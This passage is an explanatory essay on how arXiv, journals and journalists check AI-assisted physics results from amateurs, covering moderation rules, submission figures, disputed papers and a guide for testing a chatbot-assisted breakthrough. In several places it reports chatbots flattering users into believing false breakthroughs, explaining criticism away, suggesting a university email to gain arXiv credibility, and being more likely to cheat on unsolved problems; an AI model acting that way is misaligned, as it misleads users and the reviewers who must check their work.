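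Oppenheim wants researchers working on each approach to quantum gravity to publish the obstacles it has not overcome and tests that any new theory should pass. Amateurs could use these lists to find questions that specialists agree are open, as Price did with the Erdős website. They would still need a specialist to judge whether they had overcome an obstacle or only assumed it away.

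## Who checks a result that comes from outside the field

According to von Hippel, some readers who wrote to him had results that neither journals nor arXiv's moderators would acknowledge. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had found a mistake. The moderators mostly decide whether a paper belongs on the server, and a journal editor can reject one without sending it to referees, so an amateur can try both and still not know whether the calculation is right.

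### What arXiv's moderators look for

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field, usually a doctorate. They can decline a paper because it isn't original or significant enough, because it needs a lot of revision, or because the author prepared it carelessly. They don't give feedback, so the author may never learn what the problem was. Authors can appeal, but arXiv sometimes asks them to get the paper into a journal first, and it reserves the right to decline even papers that journals have published.

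Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv in 1991, calls this "career review" rather than peer review. He told Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, that an experienced moderator could often judge a paper at a glance. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong would usually fail. Singh explains that this is because such authors rarely show that they understand why their claim is so unlikely or know who has already worked on it, not because moderators object to new ideas. Von Hippel judges his correspondents on similar grounds, though unlike a moderator he hasn't seen their papers.

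Moderators learn less from a quick look at a paper now that anyone can produce one that looks right. Ginsparg saw this on a hike with his son, who asked a language model how to publicize a "new theory of the universe". In under five minutes they had a paper with figures and references but no technical content. They also had instructions for submitting it to arXiv, including a suggestion to register with a university email address because arXiv treated one as a sign of credibility. Moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day, but Ginsparg said that in the new papers the abstract and even single paragraphs can look reasonable, and readers notice that something is badly wrong only when they try to follow the logic.

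### Endorsement and the new rules

Authors who are new to a subject area on arXiv may need an endorsement from someone who has recently posted enough papers in it. arXiv asks endorsers to check that the paper suits the subject area, not to vouch for the result. It also asks them not to endorse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field or whose work has no connection to current research.

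arXiv advises authors who don't know an endorser to start with the papers they cite, since each abstract page has a link that shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. This is very close to what von Hippel expects of a serious amateur, but someone whose chatbot chose the references may be writing to people whose papers they have never opened.

Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, describes how arXiv tightened its rules four times in less than a year. Most of the changes weren't aimed at an amateur with a single paper:

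| Date | New rule | Effect on an amateur with one physics paper |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and opinion papers must pass peer review first | None |
| January 2026 | A university email address no longer qualifies a new author by itself | Closes a shortcut for those with, say, an alumni address; others already needed an endorser |
| May 2026 | One-year suspension for unchecked AI output | A serious risk if a chatbot supplied the references |
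| October 2026 | Two new submissions a month, and three under consideration at once | Little, unless the author keeps resubmitting |

Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the January rule was "mostly to try and discourage very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The rule also gives specialists more strangers to assess. Monperrus, a researcher, receives many endorsement requests and attributes part of the increase to generative AI. He requires people to pass three checks before he endorses them. The first is a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, which doesn't show whether they know the subject.

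In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that arXiv's endorsement requirement puts some groups at a disadvantage. The researcher had told arXiv about a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher had also proposed that arXiv provisionally hold a paper while its own staff reviewed it. The letter shows that the rule can be hard on people without contacts, but it isn't evidence that any particular paper was sound.

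Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv suspends authors only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote. Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model, such as one telling the author to replace made-up measurements with actual data. Suspended authors can ask to return after a year, but arXiv will accept only peer-reviewed work from some of them, typically for their first three papers. An amateur can avoid most of this risk by patiently looking up every reference, which doesn't require knowing physics.

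The October cap is meant for people who submit far more often. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers, which can delay good ones by days or weeks. The cap applies to whoever submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is now limiting how much science becomes public each month to what its volunteers have time to read. She also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. An amateur who revises a declined theory and resubmits it twice in a month would therefore have to wait until the next month to try again.

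### How much more there is to check

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the announcement of the cap. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. September's papers also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, compared with about 2,500 in an average month of 2023.

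In 2023, arXiv had 205 moderators and received about 17,000 papers a month, or about 83 each. With the same number of moderators, each would have had 197 in September 2026. Moderators can't read more carefully while handling more than twice as many papers, so they have to rely more on quick clues such as who endorsed the author.

The author cap hasn't reduced submissions to the preprint server. October's total was 42,152, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose by only about 1%, so the cap may have slowed the growth.

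These totals cover every subject, and the increase is uneven. According to Avasthi, submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, which is far faster than the total. The totals also don't measure how many papers a language model wrote. Some of the growth must come from competent researchers who now work faster.

Rejections are better evidence that poor papers are increasing. According to Ginsparg's figures, arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable until 2023, then climbed sharply. He told Singh that the increase came mainly from new submitters rather than regular contributors whose standards had slipped. Some of the newcomers want to pad their CVs, but others believe in their results after long encouragement from a chatbot. He gave the example of a man who spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics, evidently Allan Brooks or someone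 like him. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that by July 2026 the number of papers arXiv held back for a closer look was growing even faster than the number it rejected.

Smaller servers have the same trouble. The engineering preprint server engrXiv declined about half of its submissions after an influx of papers that sounded technical but proved unsound when read closely (engrXiv, 2025).

Researchers have also counted references to papers that don't exist, which are easier to identify than bad reasoning. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others that found nearly 150,000 of them. In biomedicine, the share of papers with at least one fake reference rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026, according to the technology outlet TNW. A fake reference shows that the author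 was careless, but the result may still be correct, and a nonsensical theory of dark matter can cite only real papers. So these counts don't measure how many wrong physics papers get through.

### When referees miss a mistake

Journals are supposed to be stricter. An editor may send a paper to referees, who recommend that the journal accept it, ask for changes or reject it. The author usually sees their reports, so an amateur whose paper gets this far may learn what is wrong with it. But referees are busy and normally unpaid, and they seldom redo a long calculation from the beginning.

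Peer reviewers can miss serious mistakes by professionals too. The physicist Steve Hsu announced that the well-known journal *Physics Letters B* had published an article of his based on an original idea from GPT-5. Oppenheim, who later criticized Chandrasekaran's theory, read it and eventually concluded that it was wrong. He warned of more "papers that pass peer review because they look technically correct". In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit thought even this was too optimistic. ("Slop" is a common term for poor material mass-produced with AI.) Woit argued that fundamental theory already had strong incentives to produce bad papers and no way to recognize and stop them, so AI would overwhelm the field with them.

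Commenters on his blog disagreed about both the article and the forecast. One, signing as Sabine, thought "nonsense" was a harsh description and said that GPT had become quite good at physics, although it lacked originality and tended to guess at mathematics instead of working it out. She hoped that a flood of papers would do some good, because journals might finally stop publishing papers about new kinds of dark matter particles if anyone could invent one and have the mathematics ready to submit. Woit replied that he couldn't see how this would teach referees to tell worthwhile work from worthless work. Another commenter defended the word "nonsense", saying that the article claimed to show one thing but tested for something else.

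Hsu is a trained physicist who got an AI-assisted paper into a respected journal, and another physicist then found what he considered a basic error in it. Neither Hsu's training nor peer review had prevented this, though one disputed paper can't show how often referees fail. Woit has since noted that high-energy theorists are posting markedly more preprints each month, which he attributes to language models, and says he has heard of few significant new results among them. He has criticized theoretical physics for many years, however, and would probably have been gloomy about it even without GPT-5.

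Language models may also write some referees' reports. A commenter on Woit's post said that a large publisher had used AI to write reports on their paper so that it needed fewer human referees. This is a single anonymous account, but if the practice spreads, an amateur could develop a theory with a chatbot, send it to a journal and get approval from another chatbot with the same blind spots.

### The composer and the thin shell

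Brandon Yates, a composer in Las Vegas who writes music for the animated series *Death Battle*, has no formal training in physics. On 20 June 2026 the *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics* published his paper on general relativity, listing him as an independent researcher. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* describes what happened before and after publication.

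In January, Yates had watched a series of online lectures by Eric Poisson, a Canadian specialist in relativity. Physicists can join two different spacetimes, such as the inside and outside of a collapsing shell of matter, along a surface. The rules for doing this, called junction conditions, determine how much matter must be on the surface. Yates wrote a computer algebra program to explore them. By March he had a result he thought was new, about cases in which the shell's density is zero. The spacetimes in his result, named after the physicist P. C. Vaidya, describe the surroundings of a body that gains or loses mass through radiation.

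Yates spent some weeks trying to understand the result, then a couple more searching the literature and deciding whether to submit it. He said the referees asked only for a few changes to the presentation, and one of their complaints was that he hadn't used his keywords enough. If so, they either found nothing wrong with the mathematics or didn't check it closely.

The day after publication, a physicist who didn't want Retraction Watch to print his full name emailed the journal. He pointed out that Yates appeared to have no education in science or mathematics, and inferred that Yates had probably used AI to generate such a technical paper. Retraction Watch doesn't report that the physicist identified any mistake in the paper.

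Yates said he had used AI for academic phrasing, typesetting and help with a Python script that checked the results. He maintained that the mathematics rested on exact symbolic calculations and didn't depend on AI output. The two statements aren't entirely consistent, since an error in the script could have affected the check. But by Yates's account, AI had a much smaller part in the paper than in the results that readers sent to von Hippel.

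The journal looked into the complaint and found no evidence that Yates had used AI improperly. Francesco Bajardi, one of its executive editors, said the journal couldn't be certain and that Yates's lack of affiliation and background was "clearly suspicious", but it stopped investigating because it had no proof. Poisson saw no sign of major AI involvement either. He called the paper a straightforward exercise "with no particular interest nor novelty", but found nothing objectionable in it.

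Poisson's opinion is the most useful here because he knows the subject and read the paper for its content. It suggests that the anonymous physicist was wrong to treat a missing degree as a reason to doubt the paper, and that the referees were generous, since a publishable result is supposed to be new and to interest at least a few specialists. Plenty of trained physicists publish routine exercises too, so referees don't make this mistake only with amateurs.

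One Retraction Watch reader thought that nobody without a background in physics could write a paper like Yates's, so a chatbot must have done it. Another suggested that Yates give a talk to experts and answer their questions, which would at least show whether he understood his own result. Someone who claimed to be an academic in a similar field replied that no one would invite Yates, and that many authors couldn't defend their papers in person.

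Yates said he had no reason to fudge anything, because he already had a successful career and did physics for pleasure. He is now taking online courses, hopes to get a degree and has looked for a mentor but not yet found one. He did not claim a breakthrough, and he did much of what von Hippel recommends. He learned from a specialist, searched the literature and sent the paper to a journal that covers the subject.

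### Why a journalist needs a specialist first

Von Hippel's editors won't publish a story unless an independent expert speaks well of the result, so he couldn't have reported a result like Yates's on his own judgement. On 4gravitons, he therefore tells amateurs who want coverage to get a specialist excited about the work first, and then to contact him together with that specialist.

If the specialist has joined the project by then, von Hippel will still need someone else to comment, because a co-author isn't independent. But his advice is useful, because the amateur gets a real check before any publicity and the journalist gets someone who can explain the result and suggest who else to call.

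Editors use the rule to decide what is worth reporting, which isn't quite the same as deciding what is true. Yates's paper would fail it even if every equation is right, because Poisson found the result uninteresting. A result can also pass without anyone checking it line by line. An expert who talks to a reporter may have spent an afternoon with the paper, whereas Dixon took two weeks to verify the nine-loop amplitude. When specialists disagree, as they do about Chandrasekaran's theory, a reporter who keeps calling will probably find one who favours it, though a careful reporter would also print the objections.

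A specialist's private opinion can help the amateur more than any of this. Someone who knows the subject can name the equation that fails or the experiment that rules the theory out, which arXiv's moderators won't do and a journal may not. But specialists have no obligation to answer. Von Hippel writes that the right people "aren't hard to find". Their names are easy to look up, but getting their time is harder, as Yates has learned, and it will become more so if chatbots keep leading new people to write to them.

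### Two ways to be wrong about an outsider

Moderators, editors and journalists can let nonsense through or reject a sound result. When they have little time for each paper, they usually can't make one mistake less often without making the other more often.

Suppose 1,000 outsiders each submit a paper and 10 of the papers are correct. (All figures here are invented.) Lenient moderators accept 80% of the correct papers and 20% of the wrong ones, so they post 8 correct papers and 198 wrong ones. Strict moderators accept 40% of the correct papers and 2% of the wrong ones, so they post 4 correct papers and about 20 wrong ones. A posted paper chosen at random has about a 1 in 26 chance of being correct under the lenient policy and about a 1 in 6 chance under the strict one.

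The strict moderators have kept out 178 more wrong papers but also 4 correct ones, or about 45 wrong papers for each correct one. Their policy makes sense if keeping out a correct paper does less harm than posting 45 wrong ones. That is probably true for a routine exercise in general relativity and clearly false for a correct theory of quantum gravity, though hardly any of the papers that claim to contain such a theory will be right.

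Rejecting a good paper also does less harm if its author can try elsewhere. A journal may accept a paper that arXiv declined, or a specialist may read it after an editor has rejected it. However, this helps only if moderators, editors and specialists judge papers differently. If they all look first for a university address or a familiar name, they will all reject the same outsider, and three rejections will be little more evidence against the paper than one.

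We know much less about sound papers that are rejected than about bad ones that are published. Anyone can read a published paper and find the mistake, as Oppenheim did with Hsu's. Rejected papers mostly stay private, and arXiv's rejection figures don't show how many were right. The figures therefore don't rule out that one of von Hippel's correspondents has a good result that everyone has rejected, though Ginsparg's account of what new submitters send in suggests that such people are rare.

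Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, asks why someone who comes up with an interesting theory during a weekend with a chatbot shouldn't share it. The theory may be wrong or old, but so may a professional's. He would let people publish, but make clear to readers what had been checked in each contribution. He would also reward researchers who replicate and correct other people's work. This would avoid many unfair refusals, since server space is cheap. It wouldn't produce more specialists to do the checking, and Hahnel himself asks who would do it.

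### Other ways to get a check

An amateur can already publish without anyone's permission. The open letter, for example, is on Zenodo, the repository where Anthropic put its nine-loop files. Posting there dates a result and lets other people find it, but Zenodo doesn't check the physics. A reader of Retraction Watch recommended a website where a panel of AI models reviews independent researchers' papers. The panel might catch simple errors before a specialist has to, and Hahnel also wants authors to use AI this way. But it may also approve a flawed theory that another chatbot has already approved.

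A proof checker such as Lean can verify a purely mathematical result, so a specialist may not need to read a long proof by a stranger. But few theories of dark matter or quantum gravity are written in a form that a proof checker can check.

Amateurs have also been able to pay for a physicist's time. The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder offered Skype conversations at $50 for 20 minutes. In a 2016 essay for *Aeon*, she wrote that most of her callers wanted advice on theories they had been developing, often for years. Many were retired or close to it and had worked in engineering or a similar field. They had usually learned their physics from popular accounts and took the metaphors literally because they didn't know the mathematics behind them. She wrote that she hadn't learned any new physics from them, but had stopped thinking of them as crackpots.

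An amateur who pays a physicist gets a reply, and a physicist who charges by the minute can be patient. Hossenfelder also brought in colleagues from other areas of physics, which was necessary if von Hippel is right about how narrow specialists are. Twenty minutes is enough to tell someone that their theory has no equations or that an experiment ruled it out decades ago, and to suggest what to read next, but it isn't enough to verify a long calculation.

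## Whether chasing a breakthrough harms the person who chases it

Most of von Hippel's October post on 4gravitons is about whether he should believe the results that readers send him. Near the end, he adds that producing a paper without ever wanting to read one is "just plain bad for you". He thinks this suggests that you would rather do something that sounds cool and important than something you care about.

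This argument could hold even if the result were correct. Liam Price's proof was correct, but suppose he had disliked mathematics and spent a year on Erdős's problems only because he wanted to be admired. Von Hippel could accept the proof and still think Price had wasted the year.

The two arguments also concern different failings. A result is suspect if the sender hasn't read the papers, but the pursuit itself is bad for a sender who doesn't want to read them. Von Hippel's own career shows that one failing can occur without the other. For years he read papers he didn't enjoy, and the amplitudes he helped calculate were still right.

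### Two accounts of leaving physics

In the October post, von Hippel recalls telling himself for years that not enjoying papers or talks was just part of an academic's job. "Then it really cost me something," he writes, and he realized that the job wasn't worth his "superficial desire to be a physicist". He spent the next year applying to companies, which also wanted people who cared about the work. Finance firms looked for applicants who read books about finance, and data science teams looked for people who did data science projects. He had already been writing about science once a week for over a decade, out of a vague sense of obligation. He now writes about it for a living and says he is doing a lot better.

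Von Hippel links to a post from January 2024, *Well That Didn't Work* (4 gravitons), which gives a different reason for leaving. He had hoped to delay the permanent job near Paris by a year, but it had to start before the end of 2023, so he and his wife moved in August. She works in education, and as the wife of an EU citizen she had the right to work in France. Employers there believed she didn't, and because they are liable if they hire someone illegally, they wanted to see a document. The authorities took five months to open her file, and the document they then issued didn't let her work or travel. In a guest post, she described being ill without public health insurance and grieving for a relative far from home. She decided she couldn't stay, and he resigned so they could return to Denmark. He wrote that he still cared about physics, and he didn't mention disliking papers or talks.

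Both accounts can be true. What happened to his wife may be the harm he refers to in October, and a physicist who loved research might have looked for a post in yet another country instead of giving up research. But he published this explanation more than two years after he left, when journalism was going well, and people tend to remember past choices in a way that fits how things turned out. When he got the job in May 2023, he wrote on 4 gravitons that he was "extremely grateful and happy" and looked forward to joining people who worked on things he cared about.

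However, some of his earlier writing suggests that prestige had attracted him. In May 2024 he wrote about Jim Simons, the billionaire whose foundation had paid for a new physics centre at Stony Brook when von Hippel was a student there. He learned from the glass building and the garden parties with sushi buffets that theoretical physics was special, and he longed to be smart enough to stay in that world.

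### How far one career can support the claim

Von Hippel's experience shows that someone can work in a prestigious field for years without enjoying a central part of it, and be happier after leaving, but not how often this happens. He also left behind a long run of temporary contracts and went back to a country where he and his wife wanted to live. Either change could have made him happier, whatever he thought of papers.

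His year of job applications is weaker evidence still. Employers' preference for enthusiasts may explain whom they hire, but it doesn't show that everyone else would be miserable in the job. He also didn't always think that interest had to come first. While looking for work, he wrote on 4 gravitons that he could get excited about "pretty much anything" with enthusiastic and competent colleagues, though someone working alone with a chatbot doesn't have them.

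In early 2025 von Hippel posted what he thought might be his last academic paper, about using machine learning to reduce the number of equations in particle physics calculations. He chose the project partly because he wanted to do something with machine learning "for the usual trendy employability reasons", as he explained on 4 gravitons. The result was only slightly better than the best existing rule and probably not useful yet, but he enjoyed the project, learned new skills and was happy he had tried it.

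Other people's careers are consistent with his October argument. A former NASA researcher who came to prefer writing to research advises in Physics Today's *Sense of doubt* that finding something interesting isn't enough reason to do it, and that you also need to enjoy it. McTier (2023), who left academic astrophysics to set up a science communication business, calls her new career the coolest imaginable. But we know about these cases because people who leave research for writing are likely to write about it, while a physicist who is content to put up with the papers for the sake of the results has less reason to publish an essay about that.

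Von Hippel is more specific about the harm in his account of Sabine Hossenfelder, the physicist who sold consultations to amateurs. She won grants for fashionable topics that she considered pointless, and planned to work on what mattered to her on the side, but the fashionable research took all her time. An amateur could lose time in the same way by spending every evening on quantum gravity because it sounds important, but could stop more easily, since their salary doesn't depend on the research.

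### Reasons to try anyway

People may want an answer without enjoying the literature. Someone whose child has a rare disease may read medical papers with no pleasure, and nobody would call their priorities superficial. Von Hippel can reasonably expect people to *want* to read, since anyone who really wants to know what dark matter is will also want to know which answers physicists have already ruled out, and will find that in the papers. But his closing advice is to pick something you *enjoy* reading about, which is sensible for a hobby but too strict for someone with a pressing reason to find something out.

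He also tells readers to choose a subject they "don't need the AI to explain". Taken literally, this would rule out almost every beginner, and a chatbot may be the best teacher many people can get. Even Brandon Yates, the composer, started on his relativity paper after watching a specialist's lectures online. Von Hippel has spent over a decade explaining physics to the public, so he can hardly object to explanations in themselves.

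Von Hippel's best reply is in a 2025 post about learning physics. The subject gets easier for students for a while, because a few general laws replace many separate formulas. It gets harder again when they reach research, where nobody has tidied up the details yet. Someone who has only read a chatbot's explanations has seen only the tidy part, and can't know whether they would like research. So it makes sense to learn from a chatbot and then try reading a few papers before spending months on a theory.

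An amateur also has no career to lose and can stop when they lose interest, whereas von Hippel gave up a permanent post that he had spent years trying to get. But an amateur isn't paid for the work, so enjoyment is most of what they can expect from it. In another 2024 post, von Hippel described hobbyists as people who have day jobs and do research as "a pure passion project". His own example was Dungeons and Dragons, which had more than 50 optional rulebooks. In a long-running dispute about a rule for training war animals, he defended his reading by showing that the rule was written for an earlier version of the game and that its numbers matched that version. People usually agreed once he explained this, but the other reading stayed popular. He did this unpaid, and most people would find it tedious, so it is a good example of the kind of reading he recommends.

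Someone who spends only a few minutes on an attempt has little to lose. In July 2026, Zucker urged everyone to try in *You Should Do a Breakthrough*. One of his examples was Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate who gave ChatGPT a web page of open conjectures in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Hempstead told it to pick one and find a counterexample, then took a nap. ChatGPT disproved a conjecture that had been open for about 22 years. Hempstead, who said he does not care for graph theory, hadn't heard of the conjecture before.

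These are terrible priorities by von Hippel's standard, but it is hard to see what harm they did. Zucker points out that these successes are concrete counterexamples, which other people can check easily. He also expects AI companies to automate the prompting soon, so any prestige from doing it will probably fade. A theory of dark matter usually takes much longer to produce than these results did, and it is harder to check.

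In a later post on 4 gravitons about OpenAI's work on the mathematical foundations of Yang-Mills theory, von Hippel wrote that AI has made prestigious problems "a lot more tempting". Few people used to work on the Yang-Mills problem because it looked too hard to build a career on. He asked why people shouldn't try it if an attempt no longer takes a career. He added that an AI is more likely to cheat when it works on a problem it can't yet solve.

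### Advice for someone who already has a result

Von Hippel's advice is about what to work on next, so it doesn't help much if you already have a theory and want to know whether to believe it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) is a guide for people in this position, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. It lists warning signs, such as a long conversation in which the large language model (LLM) confirms the breakthrough, a user who has never published in the field, and words like "quantum" and "coherence". Another sign is that the model has told the user that their scepticism shows the idea is valid.

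Suppose a user has spent three weeks working with a chatbot on a theory of "rotational coherence", which says that gravity pulls less strongly on spinning objects. The theory has most of the warning signs, so the user tries the guide's three steps.

The user first opens a leading model that has never seen the theory, ideally from a new account, or else with memory turned off. Before reading the answer, the user decides how much weight to give it. The user then attaches a description of the theory and pastes in eggsyntax's prompt. The model has to assess whether the project is valid, new and science at all, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this looks like real research or like the work of someone who has been fooled. It must consider several possibilities, give each a probability and finish with an email to the author. The prompt doesn't reveal that the author is the user, because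 models often praise work that users present as their own.

A check with the new model might reveal that the main equation subtracts a rate of spin from a mass, which makes no more sense than subtracting minutes from kilograms. In the comments on the guide, eggsyntax reports seeing mistakes like this in posts that LessWrong rejects. eggsyntax also warns that the first chatbot will probably explain the problem away if the user gives in to the temptation to show it the criticism. The new model may start doing the same if the conversation goes on long enough.

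For the second step, the user needs a numerical prediction and an experiment that could prove it wrong. Suppose the repaired equation predicts that an object spinning 10,000 times a minute loses 0.1% of its weight. A 200-gram gyroscope should then lose 0.2 grams, which a cheap scale can detect. Ordinary physics predicts no loss large enough for the scale to detect.

Before weighing anything, the user preregisters the test by putting the prediction and the method on public record. They plan to seal the gyroscope in a case so that moving air can't disturb the scale, then weigh it 20 times spinning and 20 times still, in random order. They will abandon the theory if the gyroscope loses less than 0.1 grams on average when spinning. If single readings vary by about 0.05 grams, the difference between the two averages will have an uncertainty of about 0.016 grams (0.05 × √(2/20)).

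Suppose the average loss is 0.01 grams. That is compatible with no loss, and far too small for the theory. The first chatbot might now suggest that the real effect is 0.001%, or 0.002 grams, which this scale can't detect. But the user has a record of the original prediction and can see that it failed. If the loss had been 0.2 grams, the user would still have had to check that vibration wasn't affecting the scale.

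Only a theory that survives this goes on to the third step, where the user writes the shortest, clearest version they can and publicly asks for feedback. They link to the new model's assessment, the preregistration and the data, and explain in one sentence why the result matters. eggsyntax advises against saying more about its importance because scientists already receive large numbers of claimed breakthroughs.

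One commenter called the second step the weakest part of the guide. Scientists also build equipment and explain existing data, and they don't always start with a hypothesis. The commenter would ask instead whether the person knows the current state of the field, which is close to von Hippel's view. Reading earlier research would have been quicker than weighing the gyroscope. Researchers in Japan reported a similar weight loss in 1989, and other groups soon repeated the measurement and found none. Another commenter recommended asking a model for earlier work on the idea, because asking whether the idea is new too easily gets a yes.

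eggsyntax agreed with much of this but kept the strict version, on the grounds that people whom a chatbot had fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. The guide does exempt pure mathematics from the second step. It has no exemption for the many theories of quantum gravity that nobody can test, so they would get stuck there.

A reader who found the guide while working on a similar project felt "crushed and humiliated". They half convinced themselves that it didn't apply to them and carried on, but with a constant sense of dread. They wrote to experts, who never replied, and didn't want to post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. The reader eventually decided that only peer review could free them from the project.

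The reader's experience is better evidence of harm than von Hippel's career, because the reader was in the same position as his correspondents. But it doesn't fit his explanation very well. The reader was working in the tradition of early cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and knew its literature well enough to cite one of its founders by page number. They seem to have suffered mainly because they couldn't find out whether their ideas were any good. Eggsyntax recommends that people whose theory fails be gentle with themselves and, next time, look much earlier for a prediction they can test.
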